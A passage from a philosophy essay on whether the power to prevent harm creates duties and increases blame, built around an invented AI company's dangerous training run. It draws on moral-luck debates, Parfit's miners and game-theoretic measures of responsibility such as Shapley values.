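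He remained wary of making leverage a general basis for duties. In 2009, he objected to passages in the draft of ISO 26000, an international guide to social responsibility, that tied greater responsibility to greater influence. The drafters removed many of them, but a passage on labour in the published guide still links high influence to high responsibility.

Wood argues that the duty in the last row must come from leverage, since the company has contributed nothing. But a company with no leverage still has to look for some or think about leaving. A sceptic could therefore hold, as Sorell did, that the link creates the duty and leverage is only the means of carrying it out. Wood himself says that the strength of a company's connections does "most of the moral work". He and the sceptics disagree less than it first appears, because both would usually expect more action from the more powerful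 of two equally connected companies.

### A chief executive and a billionaire

Wood wrote about companies, but he based his conditions on duties that individuals have, so we can apply them to people. Suppose a woman with a £40 billion fortune from shipping reads about the invented company's training run. She has no shares in any AI company and knows nobody who works for one. She could stop the run by paying four of its ten researchers £5 million each to resign. That would cost her £20 million, or 0.05% of her fortune.

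The danger is substantial, she can stop the run, and she would hardly notice the cost. But her only connection to the company or to the people it may harm is that she is rich enough to interfere. On Wood's view, she has no responsibility to pay unless the danger is so immediate that the ordinary duty of rescue applies. Singer would say that she must pay if doing so would prevent the harm. Wood's view implies that she had no duty to prevent a disaster even though she could have done so very cheaply, while Singer's implies that very rich people have a duty to deal with every serious danger they could remove as cheaply.

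The chief executive is closely connected to the run because her company is building the system, she employs the people who work on it, and she accepted a job that includes deciding whether it goes ahead. She can stop the run, though how much safer that would make anyone is a separate question. Refusing to go ahead might annoy her investors or even lose her the job, but that seems an acceptable sacrifice given her close connection to the run and the seriousness of the threat.

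Most sceptics should count her as connected even without Wood's argument. Ruggie's objection was about harms that other people cause, whereas this harm would come from her own company's activities. Sorell can treat her power as the means of carrying out a duty she already has. If she approves the run and it does harm, she has contributed to that harm. On Jubb's view, her power to direct the company is enough to make her responsible for what it does. Someone who thinks only wrongful contributions count would first have to ask whether approving the run after reading the warnings was wrong. Bridgman's complaint doesn't help her, because she is deciding what her own company will do, not what society will do with a discovery.

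Wood's argument makes more difference when the danger comes from somebody else. Suppose a rival company is planning a similar run, and the chief executive knows about a flaw the rival's staff have missed. She has contributed nothing to the rival's run and can't cancel it. The Guiding Principles probably don't cover this, because a competitor is not normally a business partner or part of a company's supply chain. Wood thinks limiting responsibility to business relationships may be too narrow. On his view, it would matter that she works in the same industry, knows the rival's chief executive, and could give a warning with very little sacrifice. She ought to give the warning, even though she can't make anyone listen.

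## How an unused power to prevent harm can become blame

Suppose the chief executive never warns her rival about the flaw, and a few months later the rival's system does serious harm. Beforehand, people could say only that she ought to give the warning. Now they can ask whether she deserves blame for keeping quiet. The argument that she does has five steps:

1. She could have made the harm less likely, and this helped to give her a duty to do so.
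2. She knew about the danger, or should have known.
3. She did not do what the duty required.
4. She had no adequate excuse.
5. So she is blameworthy for not doing it.

The same argument applies to the training run at her own company. It shows at most that she is to blame for an omission. It doesn't follow that she is to blame for the harm itself, or that she is more to blame than somebody with less power.

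Singer accepts the first step in its strongest form, that the power to prevent harm is enough by itself to create the duty. The second step is less certain for the people he criticised, who knew about the refugees but mostly did not think they were doing wrong. Wenar clearly accepts the fourth step, since he blames the callous man beside the pond but not the disabled one.

Miller can accept the first step as long as power is only one of the grounds of the duty. His theory covers only how the duty is assigned, but it doesn't rule out the later steps. Young can accept a version of the first step for people who take part in an unjust structure, but she resists the conclusion. She leaves them so much choice about what to do that the third step is often hard to establish, though Nussbaum objects that this excuse can't last forever.

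Sceptics such as Sorell reject the first step, but they can accept the rest of the argument by basing the chief executive's duty on her job or her company's activities. So when it comes to her own company's run, sceptics and their opponents disagree mainly about why she can be blameworthy, and less about whether she can be. They disagree much more about whether she can be blameworthy for her silence towards the rival, because a sceptic who requires contribution to the harm will say that she had no duty to speak.

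### What she should have known

Everyone in the invented company had read the warnings. A real executive may say that she did not know of the danger, and the second step then depends on whether she should have found out. Philosophers, following Holly Smith, use the term "benighting act" for an act that makes a person blameworthy for her own ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a pilot who starts to take off without knowing that the gust lock, which keeps the plane's controls from moving on the ground, is still on. She might have committed a benighting act by skipping a check, and a chief executive might commit one by cancelling a safety test.

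On the strictest view of blame, a person is blameworthy only if her conduct can be traced to a moment when she consciously believed she was doing wrong. Gideon Rosen, who defends this view, thinks such moments are very hard to identify, because people often lose confidence in their judgement just before they act against it. Suppose that in March the chief executive thinks the run is too dangerous. By June, when she has to decide whether to approve it and a rival is about to announce something, she has persuaded herself that going ahead is at least as reasonable as stopping. If she never acted against a belief she still held, the strict view may excuse her.

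On another view, she can be blamed if she was capable of seeing that the run was wrong. Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to guide their behaviour by reasons they are not aware of, because they can't do so deliberately. This is a good defence of someone to whom the danger never occurred, but a poor one of the chief executive, who had the reasons in front of her in March and could have looked at them again.

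She may also be blameworthy without believing the run is dangerous. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who eat meat are to blame if they know they don't know whether the animal has significant moral status. Similarly, a chief executive might approve a run while knowing that nobody in the company can tell whether the system will be safe. Everyone has to act under some uncertainty, so approving a run like this can't always be wrong, but it becomes harder to defend as the possible harm gets worse.

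### Sharks in the water

The first step assumes that the person could have made the harm less likely, but she may be mistaken in believing that she could. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza imagined a man, John, who sees a child drowning and believes he could easily save the child. He is too lazy to try, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, there were sharks in the water that would have eaten him before he could complete the rescue. Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, finds it clear that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he would have been if there had been no sharks.

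According to *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, John may well still be responsible for deciding not to try to save the child and for not trying, but not for the fact that nobody saved the child. The same could be true of the chief executive who kept silent about her rival's flaw. If the rival's staff would have thrown away a letter from her unread, she is to blame for not writing it, but not for failing to prevent the harm.

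Her approval of her own company's run is different because she helped to build the system that did the damage, whereas John did not put the child in the water. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Responsibility for Omissions*, hold that people can be morally responsible for actions and consequences that were inevitable for them. On their view, she could be responsible for what her company's system did even though she could not have prevented harm of that kind.

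The case becomes harder if the obstacle is another person who never has to act. In one variation Swenson discusses, the sharks are in a pen, and an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in. In another, there are no sharks, but the observer would have given John an irresistible urge to stay on the beach if he had seriously considered a rescue. In a third, John decides to save the child and does, while a benevolent observer stands ready to give him an irresistible urge to do it if he wavers. Most people would say that John deserves credit for this rescue, even though he couldn't have avoided it.

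Swenson argues that there is no principled difference between any of these cases and the next, so if John isn't responsible for the death in the first, he isn't responsible for the rescue in the last. The rescue case has the same structure as Frankfurt's story about Jones, which persuaded many philosophers that people can be responsible for what they could not avoid. Swenson trusts the judgement about the shark case more, so he doubts the usual judgement about Jones.

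A company's board can be in the observer's position. Suppose the board wanted the run and would have reversed any order to cancel it, but never had to, because the chief executive approved the run willingly. Randolph Clarke has proposed that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. By this test, the chief executive isn't responsible for failing to stop the run, because she couldn't have stopped it whatever she intended.

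Swenson objects that Clarke's test separates responsibility for an act from responsibility for the omission it involves. Suppose Jones votes for candidate A, and a chip in his brain would have made him do so if he had formed the intention to vote for B. Followers of Frankfurt say that he is responsible for voting for A. Clarke's test implies that he isn't responsible for not voting for B, which is odd, because he knew that by voting for A he was declining to vote for B. It would be equally odd to hold the chief executive responsible for letting the run go ahead but not for failing to stop it.

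We can blame her for signing the form without settling this dispute, because she could have refused and left the board to overrule her. What the board would have done matters to whether she is also responsible for the run going ahead. On that question, her actual power matters more if Swenson is right than if Frankfurt is.

People can be wrong about their power in either direction. In Sharks, John thought he had a power that he lacked, so we can blame him for not trying to use it. The head of research may have a power that she doesn't know about, because she has never asked whether three colleagues would follow her. If she had no reason to suspect she had it, she isn't to blame for leaving it unused.

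### Difficulty and sacrifice

An excuse can be partial, so the fourth step affects how much blame a person deserves as well as whether she deserves any. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that the degree depends partly on how difficult it would have been to act well and how much the person would have had to sacrifice. She distinguishes the effort an action takes from the interests a person gives up by doing it. For example, an employee might need to spend weeks patiently persuading her colleagues, at no risk to herself, or she might end her career by pressing a button, which takes no effort.

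Together with the chance of success, effort and sacrifice go a long way towards fixing the quality of a person's opportunity to prevent harm. Some plausible details can be added to the invented company:

| | Effort | Sacrifice | Chance of stopping the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Withholding her signature | Angry investors, and possibly her job | Almost certain |
| Head of research | Refusing to work and telling three colleagues why | Probably her job | High |
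| Ordinary researcher | Finding three colleagues who will refuse with her | Probably her job | One in five |

If all three do nothing, the chief executive has the weakest excuse. The decision was also hers from the start, so she had more time to think than the researcher, who might have heard about the run a week before it began. The researcher still bears some blame, since she could fairly easily have at least asked her colleagues.

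Not every difficulty should reduce blame. A cruel man may find it very hard to be kind, but we don't usually blame him less for his cruelty. Suppose the chief executive has wanted since she was a student to build the most capable AI system in the world, and cancelling the run would deeply disappoint her. Her disappointment would excuse her much less than fear would excuse a researcher who would have to leave the country if she lost her job. People seem less to blame for avoiding a sacrifice when they could reasonably put what they would lose ahead of the risk to others.

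Someone might go further and say that difficulty matters only as evidence of how much a person cares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes P.F. Strawson's idea that when we hold people responsible, we are largely responding to the quality of their will towards others, such as goodwill, indifference or contempt. A person who won't prevent a disaster when she easily could shows that she cares very little about the victims, but her inaction tells us less if preventing it would be hard. The researcher who did nothing may care just as little as the chief executive, and may only have been lucky that she never had an easy opportunity to show it. If so, it isn't obvious that the researcher deserves less blame.

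### More blame, or more to be blamed for

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of a person's responsibility, meaning the things she is responsible for, from its degree, meaning how much blame she deserves. In *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, Hartman explains the distinction with two women who each drive home drunk, swerve and hit the kerb. One kills a pedestrian standing there, and the other, by luck, kills nobody. In Zimmerman's view, the first is responsible for more, because she is responsible for a death, but the two are equally blameworthy.

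Zimmerman could say the same about John. John makes the same lazy decision with the same beliefs whether or not there are sharks, so he is equally blameworthy in both cases, but he is to blame for the child's death only if there are no sharks.

Power increases the number of things a person can be blamed for. A chief executive can be to blame for failing to cancel projects, dismiss a reckless manager or pay for better safety tests, while an ordinary researcher can't be to blame for any of these. But having more possible failings doesn't make the executive a worse person, just as a surgeon isn't a worse person than a librarian because carelessness in surgery can kill people in more ways.

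Power can also increase the degree of blame if the person knows what she could do with it. Suppose that everyone in the company believes the run has a 10% chance of doing serious harm, and that stopping it would remove the danger. The chief executive could remove all ten points by withholding her signature. An ordinary researcher has a one in five chance of finding enough allies to stop the run, so trying would remove two points on average. If neither acts, the chief executive has knowingly left five times as much danger in place, and for a weaker reason. Her choice is worse, though nobody can measure blame finely enough to say she is exactly five times as blameworthy.

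It would be different if neither of them could have known what was at stake. Suppose each ignores a dull email about a minor fault, and only the chief executive's reply would have revealed something that stopped a disaster. Her greater power then makes the consequences of her laziness worse, but it doesn't make the laziness itself more blameworthy.

### The luck of holding power

The chief executive might answer that the form was on her desk partly by luck. The idea behind this complaint is that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle. It follows that we shouldn't judge two people differently if the only differences between them are beyond their control.

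Suppose two engineers, equally able and equally indifferent to danger, joined the company on the same day. When the founder retired, he tossed a coin to choose which of them would become chief executive. The winner approved the run, and the loser, who is still a researcher, would have approved it too. If the winner deserves more blame, it seems to be because she won a coin toss.

Philosophers call this circumstantial luck. Thomas Nagel gave the example of people who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany but might have led exemplary lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929. We condemn the collaborators, but we are much less inclined to condemn someone who did move to Argentina and would have collaborated if he had stayed.

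Zimmerman accepts the Control Principle and holds that the man in Buenos Aires is as blameworthy as the collaborators, even though he isn't responsible for anything, because he would freely have done the same things in their place. The losing engineer would likewise be as blameworthy as the chief executive, though responsible for far fewer things. This answers the complaint about unfairness, but it doesn't make the chief executive any less blameworthy.

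A drawback of this view is that many people would be blameworthy for reasons nobody will ever discover. A retired postman who has never used a computer might be as blameworthy as the chief executive, if he would have signed the form in her position. Critics doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would freely have done, and that a person can be blameworthy without being to blame for anything. The encyclopedia also includes Nathan Hanna's case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never developed the traits that help people resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she found herself in something like Nazi Germany. Hanna thinks she isn't as culpable as a real collaborator, which seems right. The losing engineer might also have become ruthless only after several years in charge, and it would be strange to blame her now for a character she never acquired.

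A more modest reply is that we don't know what the losing engineer would have done. Norvin Richards argues that a person's actions are often our best evidence of what she would do in other circumstances. We know the chief executive was willing to approve the run, because she did. So even if the two women deserve the same blame, we have good grounds for blaming only the chief executive.

Hartman raises another objection to the complaint. If fairness required us to ignore every kind of luck, we would have to ignore luck in people's upbringing and character as well as in their circumstances. A person could then be responsible for something only if she had created herself out of nothing, which is impossible. So those who think that people are sometimes blameworthy must already accept some luck, and Hartman argues that they can't reject other kinds merely because they are unfair. This is a strong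 reply to a chief executive who blames other people for their failings but excuses her own as bad luck. It doesn't prove that her position makes her more blameworthy, since there may be reasons besides unfairness to disregard her position.

### People who sought their power

Beach (2012) suggests in *Moral Luck* that the Control Principle doesn't require complete control. A person may have had no say in what options she was given, but she still controls which one she takes. The coin toss sent the form to the chief executive, but she decided to sign it. Even someone who had inherited the company against her will could have refused to sign.

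Most people who run AI companies have less reason to complain of bad luck than someone given the job by a coin toss, because they founded the company or spent years competing for promotion. Some egalitarian philosophers, who want to compensate people for bad luck, make a similar distinction. They would help a family that lost its house in an earthquake, but they may think it wrong to do as much for a man who gambled his away. Someone who seeks the power to decide whether dangerous work goes ahead has likewise chosen to risk deciding badly.

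Ambitious people also need luck. For every founder who now runs a large AI company, there may be others who worked as hard but failed to raise the money. The fact that the founder sought power shows only that she does not hold it entirely by luck.

Seeking power also affects the other steps of the argument. A person who has spent ten years trying to lead an AI company has had that long to find out what might go wrong, so it is harder for her to plead ignorance. She also knew that the job might require her to disappoint investors, so she has less reason to complain when it does. But seeking power isn't wrong in itself, and some people seek it because they hope to prevent harm. If a founder and the winner of the coin toss approved the same run with the same knowledge, the founder wouldn't obviously be much worse, though she would have fewer excuses.

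The point applies less well to senior researchers. The head of research may have wanted only to do good science and gained her colleagues' loyalty as a by-product. She chose to work on the system, so she can't call her own contribution bad luck, but she may never have wanted to decide what others would do.

### How people judge harm that nobody intended

The argument resembles one psychological account of how people ordinarily blame one another. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes that people reach a judgement of blame by asking questions in a rough order. They notice that something has violated a norm, and ask whether a person or group caused it. If so, they ask whether it was done intentionally. If it was, they consider the reasons, and blame the person or group less if those reasons justify the act. If it wasn't, they ask whether the person or group should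 have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity).

People would follow both paths in judging a harmful training run. The chief executive approved the run intentionally, so they would ask about her reasons. She didn't intend the harm, so they would also ask whether it was her job to prevent it and whether she could have. On this model, being able to prevent harm isn't enough for blame, because people also look for an obligation to prevent it, and they ask about obligation and ability only when they already regard someone as a cause.

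Malle and colleagues also think that people who blame someone owe others an explanation. In their view, it is acceptable to say that an act is just wrong without giving a reason, but not to say that someone deserves blame without giving one. They quote a person whose explanation mentioned capacity, who blamed a police department because "they could have nipped this in the bud". They support the distinction between blame and wrongness with a study of how ordinary people define blame, in which fewer than 2% of the definitions mentioned the wrongness of an act.

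The model describes how people assign blame, which they can do badly. The *Moral Luck* entry describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery that used pairs of stories differing only in their outcomes. Participants who read both stories tended to find the two people in them equally blameworthy. When participants read only one story, those who read about the more harmful outcome assigned more blame. Nearly all of this difference arose because they also thought the person in the harmful story had been more negligent, although the two people had behaved identically.

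After a disaster at an AI company, the public will see only one story, as those participants did, and may infer from the terrible result that the chief executive was careless. A fairer test is to imagine that she made the same decision on the same evidence and nothing went wrong, and then ask how careless the decision looks. If it still looks reckless, the decision itself is enough to show that she deserves blame.

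### What people expect AI developers to prevent

Two studies from 2026 assign AI developers a large share of the responsibility for preventing harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others said. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 types of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they rated how responsible seven kinds of people and organisations were, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

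Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. The experts still thought them among the most vulnerable, with median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. One expert argued that the affected public lacks the power to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability.

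These ratings fit the idea that responsibility follows power, but they can't show that power creates it. The researchers told the experts to count three things as responsibility: an actor's obligation to lead efforts against a risk, its ability to address the risk and its causal influence on the harm. The experts gave one rating for all three. A developer could get a 5 because it ought to act, because it can act, because it is causing the problem, or for some combination of these reasons. Singer and Sorell could therefore both accept the result and disagree about the reason for it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate who could act from who should.

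The study is more useful for the second step of the argument. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average estimate fell to 12%. The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and have no record as forecasters, so the figures could well be too high. But a chief executive who has read them can't say that nobody warned her, or that everyone thought precautions were useless.

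Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, reach a similar allocation by borrowing from criminology. Theories of crime prevention assign duties to people according to what they control, whatever their intentions. A parent may control a likely offender, for example, while a shopkeeper controls the place where a theft might happen. Lemieux and Abouzeid give AI developers the main responsibility for preventing most kinds of misconduct by AI agents, because developers control how they train and monitor the agents. The companies that test or deploy the agents, the people who operate them and the platforms on which they act have smaller shares, or the main share in particular cases. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign no responsibility to the AI system, because it controls none of the conditions that led to its conduct.

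Lemieux and Abouzeid also limit what follows from control. In some of the incidents they studied, one of the least burdensome precautions was available to a victim or to a platform that the agents misused. Wenar's principle might make that party responsible first. But they say that being able to prevent someone else's misconduct doesn't by itself create a duty to do so, and that any duty also depends on resources, proportion and an independent legal or contractual obligation. On this point they are closer to Ruggie than to Singer.

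They are just as careful about blame. Their allocation covers what each party should do from now on. They write that it "does not allocate culpability or blame", and it isn't a finding of legal liability either. This restraint is sensible, because control bears mainly on the first step of the argument. One of the failures they list for developers is that staff did not escalate warning signs in late May. To blame a particular executive or researcher for that failure, we would need to know whether she saw the signs and understood them, whether she could have paused the work, and what she did instead.

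## Whether blame has to match causal share

A chief executive who approved a harmful training run might complain that she is getting far more than an eleventh of the blame for a run that eleven people made possible. She is assuming that blame can be divided into shares, and that each person's share of the blame should match their causal share. People who say that she is to blame "beyond her causal share" may also assume that blame can be divided, and mean that her share of it should be larger than her causal share. Or they may be making the weaker claim that she deserves more blame than somebody who contributed just as much, which could be true even if blame can't be divided into shares.

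### Blame as a pie

Therapists sometimes ask people who feel very guilty about a past event to draw a pie chart, with a slice for everyone who was responsible. The exercise is supposed to help them see that their own slice is smaller than they had thought. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues that it depends on what he calls the pie fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each event, so that one person can have more of it only if others have less.

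Suppose a man shoots his enemy dead. He is fully responsible for the death. Now suppose a second man, acting separately, fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim. If responsibility were a fixed total divided among those who caused the death, the second man's shot would halve the first man's share. But the first man has done exactly what he did before, and his bullet was still enough to kill. Kaiserman concludes, as Michael Zimmerman did in the 1980s, that both men can be fully responsible. Courts seem to agree, since murderers don't get shorter sentences merely because there were several of them, as Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*.

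Other people's actions can still affect someone's responsibility indirectly. In another of Kaiserman's cases, two men each shoot a victim so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Each man has then only helped to cause the death, so Kaiserman thinks each is less responsible for it than a lone killer would be. Zimmerman disagrees, because every killer depends on some outside help, even if it is only that his victim isn't wearing a bulletproof vest. Kaiserman replies that when we assign responsibility, we treat the missing vest as background and the second bullet as a cause. That seems right, but it may not matter much for blame. Neither man knew that the victim was hardy, and Kaiserman allows that each may be as blameworthy as if his own bullet had been enough.

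In the invented company, the run needed the chief executive's approval and seven researchers, but ten worked on it. A researcher can't say she is less to blame because three of her colleagues were unnecessary, just as the first gunman can't say he is less to blame because there was a second. She also doesn't pass her responsibility to the chief executive by following orders, because they can both be fully responsible for the run. On Kaiserman's view, even if the chief executive had threatened to sack anyone who refused, a researcher who weighed the threat and gave in would still be responsible for her work, though the threat might be a good excuse.

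Young thought that when we find one person liable, we usually clear everyone else. If Kaiserman is right, people who reason this way are mistaken, and we can heavily blame both the chief executive and the head of research.

### Parfit's miners

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued against a related idea he called the share-of-the-total view, which holds that when several people produce a benefit together, each counts as producing an equal part of it.

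Suppose a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save them all. Four volunteers are available. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, those ten people die and no more miners are saved, since the other four would have saved them all without you. On the share-of-the-total view, you should still join, because each of the five rescuers is credited with saving twenty people, which is more than ten.

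Now suppose there are only three other volunteers, and that you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners would be twenty-five, so on this view you should go and save the fifty. If you do, all hundred miners die. Parfit thought that in both cases you should ignore shares and compare the outcomes of joining and not joining.

The second case closely resembles the position of an ordinary researcher whose three colleagues are ready to refuse and are waiting for her. If the run would kill a hundred people unless it was stopped, her refusal would save all hundred. She would be wrong to think that only twenty-five of them depended on her.

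Comparing outcomes in this way is a problem when more people act than are needed to cause the harm. Neither of the two gunmen made any difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but both clearly acted wrongly. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He defined the group responsible for those acts as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rule excludes bystanders, but in the invented company it seems to exclude too many people. The chief executive could have stopped the run by herself, so she alone would make up the group, and the ordinary researchers would be left out.

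Parfit accepted that his rule needed an addition for cases with no single smallest group. One natural addition would include anyone in a group that could have stopped the run only if all its members acted together. Any four ordinary researchers form such a group, so the addition would include every ordinary researcher.

*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports the philosopher Ben Eggleston's objection that Parfit contradicts himself. Parfit rejected the share-of-the-total view, but he now seems to hold that merely taking part in something can matter morally. The two positions look compatible, though, because it can be wrong to take part in a killing even if no fraction of the death counts as yours.

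### Dividing a bill

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. Suppose the run does £11 million of damage and the eleven people must pay for it. If one of them pays less, the others must pay more or the victims will go short. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, mention a standard doctrine of American law that lets a victim recover the whole sum from one wrongdoer if the other has no money. A researcher's bankruptcy could therefore increase what the chief executive has to pay, but it couldn't make her more blameworthy.

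How responsible people are can still affect how much each should pay. In *Distributing Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros (2020) starts from the common view that a person's responsibility affects whether it is fair to punish her, make her pay compensation or leave her worse off than others. He also accepts that two people can each be fully responsible for the same event. These claims are compatible. If two people are equally responsible for £1,000 of damage, it may be fair for each to pay £500, whether both are fully or only slightly responsible.

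Tadros also claims that responsibility for wrongdoing is itself a burden that others can distribute fairly or unfairly. He imagines a teacher who has to seat two very similar boys, Billy and Bobby. Whichever boy sits next to Jack will become his friend and, at twenty, will let Jack talk him into assaulting someone. If the teacher foresaw this, Tadros thinks she should toss a coin to decide who sits there. If she could instead seat the boys so that each committed a less serious wrong, and the victim was no worse off overall, he thinks she should, because it is usually fairer to share a burden than to put it all on one person.

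People who design companies make decisions a little like the teacher's. A founder who lets one person approve dangerous runs creates a job in which somebody can do a very serious wrong. Requiring three signatures spreads that risk. Tadros's argument gives the founder a reason to spread it, but public safety matters much more. If three people would each sign carelessly because they relied on the other two, one person who took the decision seriously would be better.

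### Three ways to measure causal share

The simplest measure of causal share is a head count. Eleven people made the run possible, so each has a 1/11 share, or about 9%. This doesn't reflect the fact that the run could have gone ahead without any particular researcher, but not without the chief executive.

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that takes account of this. A person is decisive if the result would have been different had she alone acted differently. A person's "degree of responsibility" depends on how close she was to being decisive. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made her decisive, and it is zero if she was not a cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters is decisive and scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch sides before any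 one vote was decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

In the invented company, the chief executive could have stopped the run alone, so k is 0 and she scores 1. If one researcher had refused, the nine others would still have been enough. She would have been decisive only if three others had already refused, leaving exactly seven including her. So k is 3 and she scores 1/4, as do the other nine. The eleven scores add up to 3.5, which is no objection, because they are not meant to be shares of a total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the measure, has a similar example with unequal power. A voter who controls eight votes is decisive and scores 1, while another voter on the same side scores 1/2, because she would have been decisive if he had split his votes evenly.

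Chockler and Halpern admit that their measure misses some differences. It gives a score of 1 to the only voter in an election won 1–0 and to each of the 100 winning voters in an election won 100–99, though one of those 100 might reasonably feel that he was not the only person to blame. They suggest that the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, might distinguish the two cases.

The Shapley value is based on every order in which people could join a project one at a time. In each order, one person is decisive, because the project becomes possible when she joins. A person's Shapley value is the fraction of these orders in which she is decisive. The only voter in the 1–0 election gets 100%. In the 100–99 election, the winner needed all hundred of his votes, so each of his voters gets 1%.

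For the training run, there are eleven places in the order. The chief executive is decisive if at least seven researchers have joined before her, which happens when she comes eighth, ninth, tenth or eleventh. Her value is therefore 4/11, or about 36%. In the other 7/11 of the orders, a researcher is decisive. The ten researchers are equally likely to be decisive, so each has a value of a tenth of 7/11, or about 6%.

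| Measure | Chief executive | Each researcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 1/11 (9%) | 1/11 (9%) | 100% |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/4 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 4/11 (36%) | 7/110 (6%) | 100% |

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a bill. If the damage came to £11 million, the chief executive would pay £4 million and each researcher £700,000. But it would be a strange way to measure blame. If the company had employed only seven researchers, the run would have needed all of them as well as the chief executive, and each of the eight would have had a share of 12.5%. Adding three spare researchers nearly triples the chief executive's share and roughly halves that of each original researcher, although she signs the same form and they do the same work.

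The degree of responsibility has a similar drawback. Each researcher scores 1 if there are seven and 1/4 if there are ten. A researcher could therefore lower her score by persuading three friends to join the project, but it seems odd that this would make her less blameworthy.

Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy. That isn't quite fair, since their scores have no fixed total, but he is right that a person can score lower merely because other people did the same thing. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, and they say it leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. Most of Kaiserman's objection no longer applies if we treat the measure as one of how close someone was to being decisive, rather than how badly she behaved.

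### The head of research

The calculations so far have treated the ten researchers as deciding separately, which is wrong for the head of research. If she had refused, three colleagues would have joined her, leaving only six, so she could have stopped the run alone, as the chief executive could. But each measure gives her the same share as a researcher whom nobody would follow.

We can account for her influence in the formulas by describing the company more accurately. When we add that three researchers will work only if she does, she becomes decisive, and her degree of responsibility rises from 1/4 to 1.

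Her Shapley value rises too. Without her and her three followers, at most six researchers remain, so the run now needs the chief executive, the head of research and at least six of the other nine. One of those nine is decisive only if she is the sixth of them to join and both leaders have already joined. If we add the chief executive at random to an ordering of the nine, six of the ten possible places are before the sixth researcher. If the chief executive is in one of those six, then seven of the eleven possible places for the head of research are also early enough. The chance that both leaders join in time is therefore 6/10 × 7/11, or 21/55. The nine researchers share this 21/55, about 4% each, and the two leaders divide the remaining 34/55 equally, about 31% each.

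This describes much better who could have stopped the run. It also shows again why these percentages can't measure blame. The chief executive's share has fallen from 36% to 31% only because one of her employees has loyal colleagues, and that doesn't make her decision any more excusable. The three followers' shares have fallen too, though each of them could have refused without waiting for anyone.

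The head of research may not have known that anyone would follow her. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for such cases, called degree of blame, which averages a person's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely she thought each was before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that exactly one of their rifles has live bullets but not which one. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

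Suppose the head of research thought there was an even chance that her three colleagues would follow her. Her degree of responsibility would be 1 if they would and 1/4 if they wouldn't, so her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. If she had been certain nobody would follow her, her degree of blame would be 1/4. Chockler and Halpern add that a court might ask what a person should have believed instead of what she did believe, which would stop her from reducing her blame by never thinking about her influence. This measure is closer to ordinary blame than the others, but it leaves out how difficult it would have been to refuse.

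### How people judge members of a group

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people hold members of a group responsible according to how decisive they were. In an early experiment that Lagnado and colleagues describe, people played in imaginary teams of four, and each member had to estimate the number of triangles in a complicated drawing. When more players failed than it took to lose the game, people blamed each of them less the further that player was from being decisive. But blame also depended on things that had no effect on the result. In one version, any player who was off by more than two lost the game for the team, yet people put more blame on a player who was off by four than on one who was off by three.

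Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested a simpler explanation for the main pattern, that people divide a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who fails. They used another game for teams of four, in which each player had to click on a moving dot enough times before time ran out. In one version, the team won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. When A failed and the team lost, people blamed A more if C was the only player who had succeeded than if B was. Three players failed in both cases, so an equal split can't explain the difference. The team no longer needed A once B had succeeded, but if only C had succeeded, it still needed either A or B.

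When all four players failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't predict this, because all four were equally far from being decisive. The finding suggests that people hold someone more responsible if the team could not have won without her, even when her failure alone didn't lose the game.

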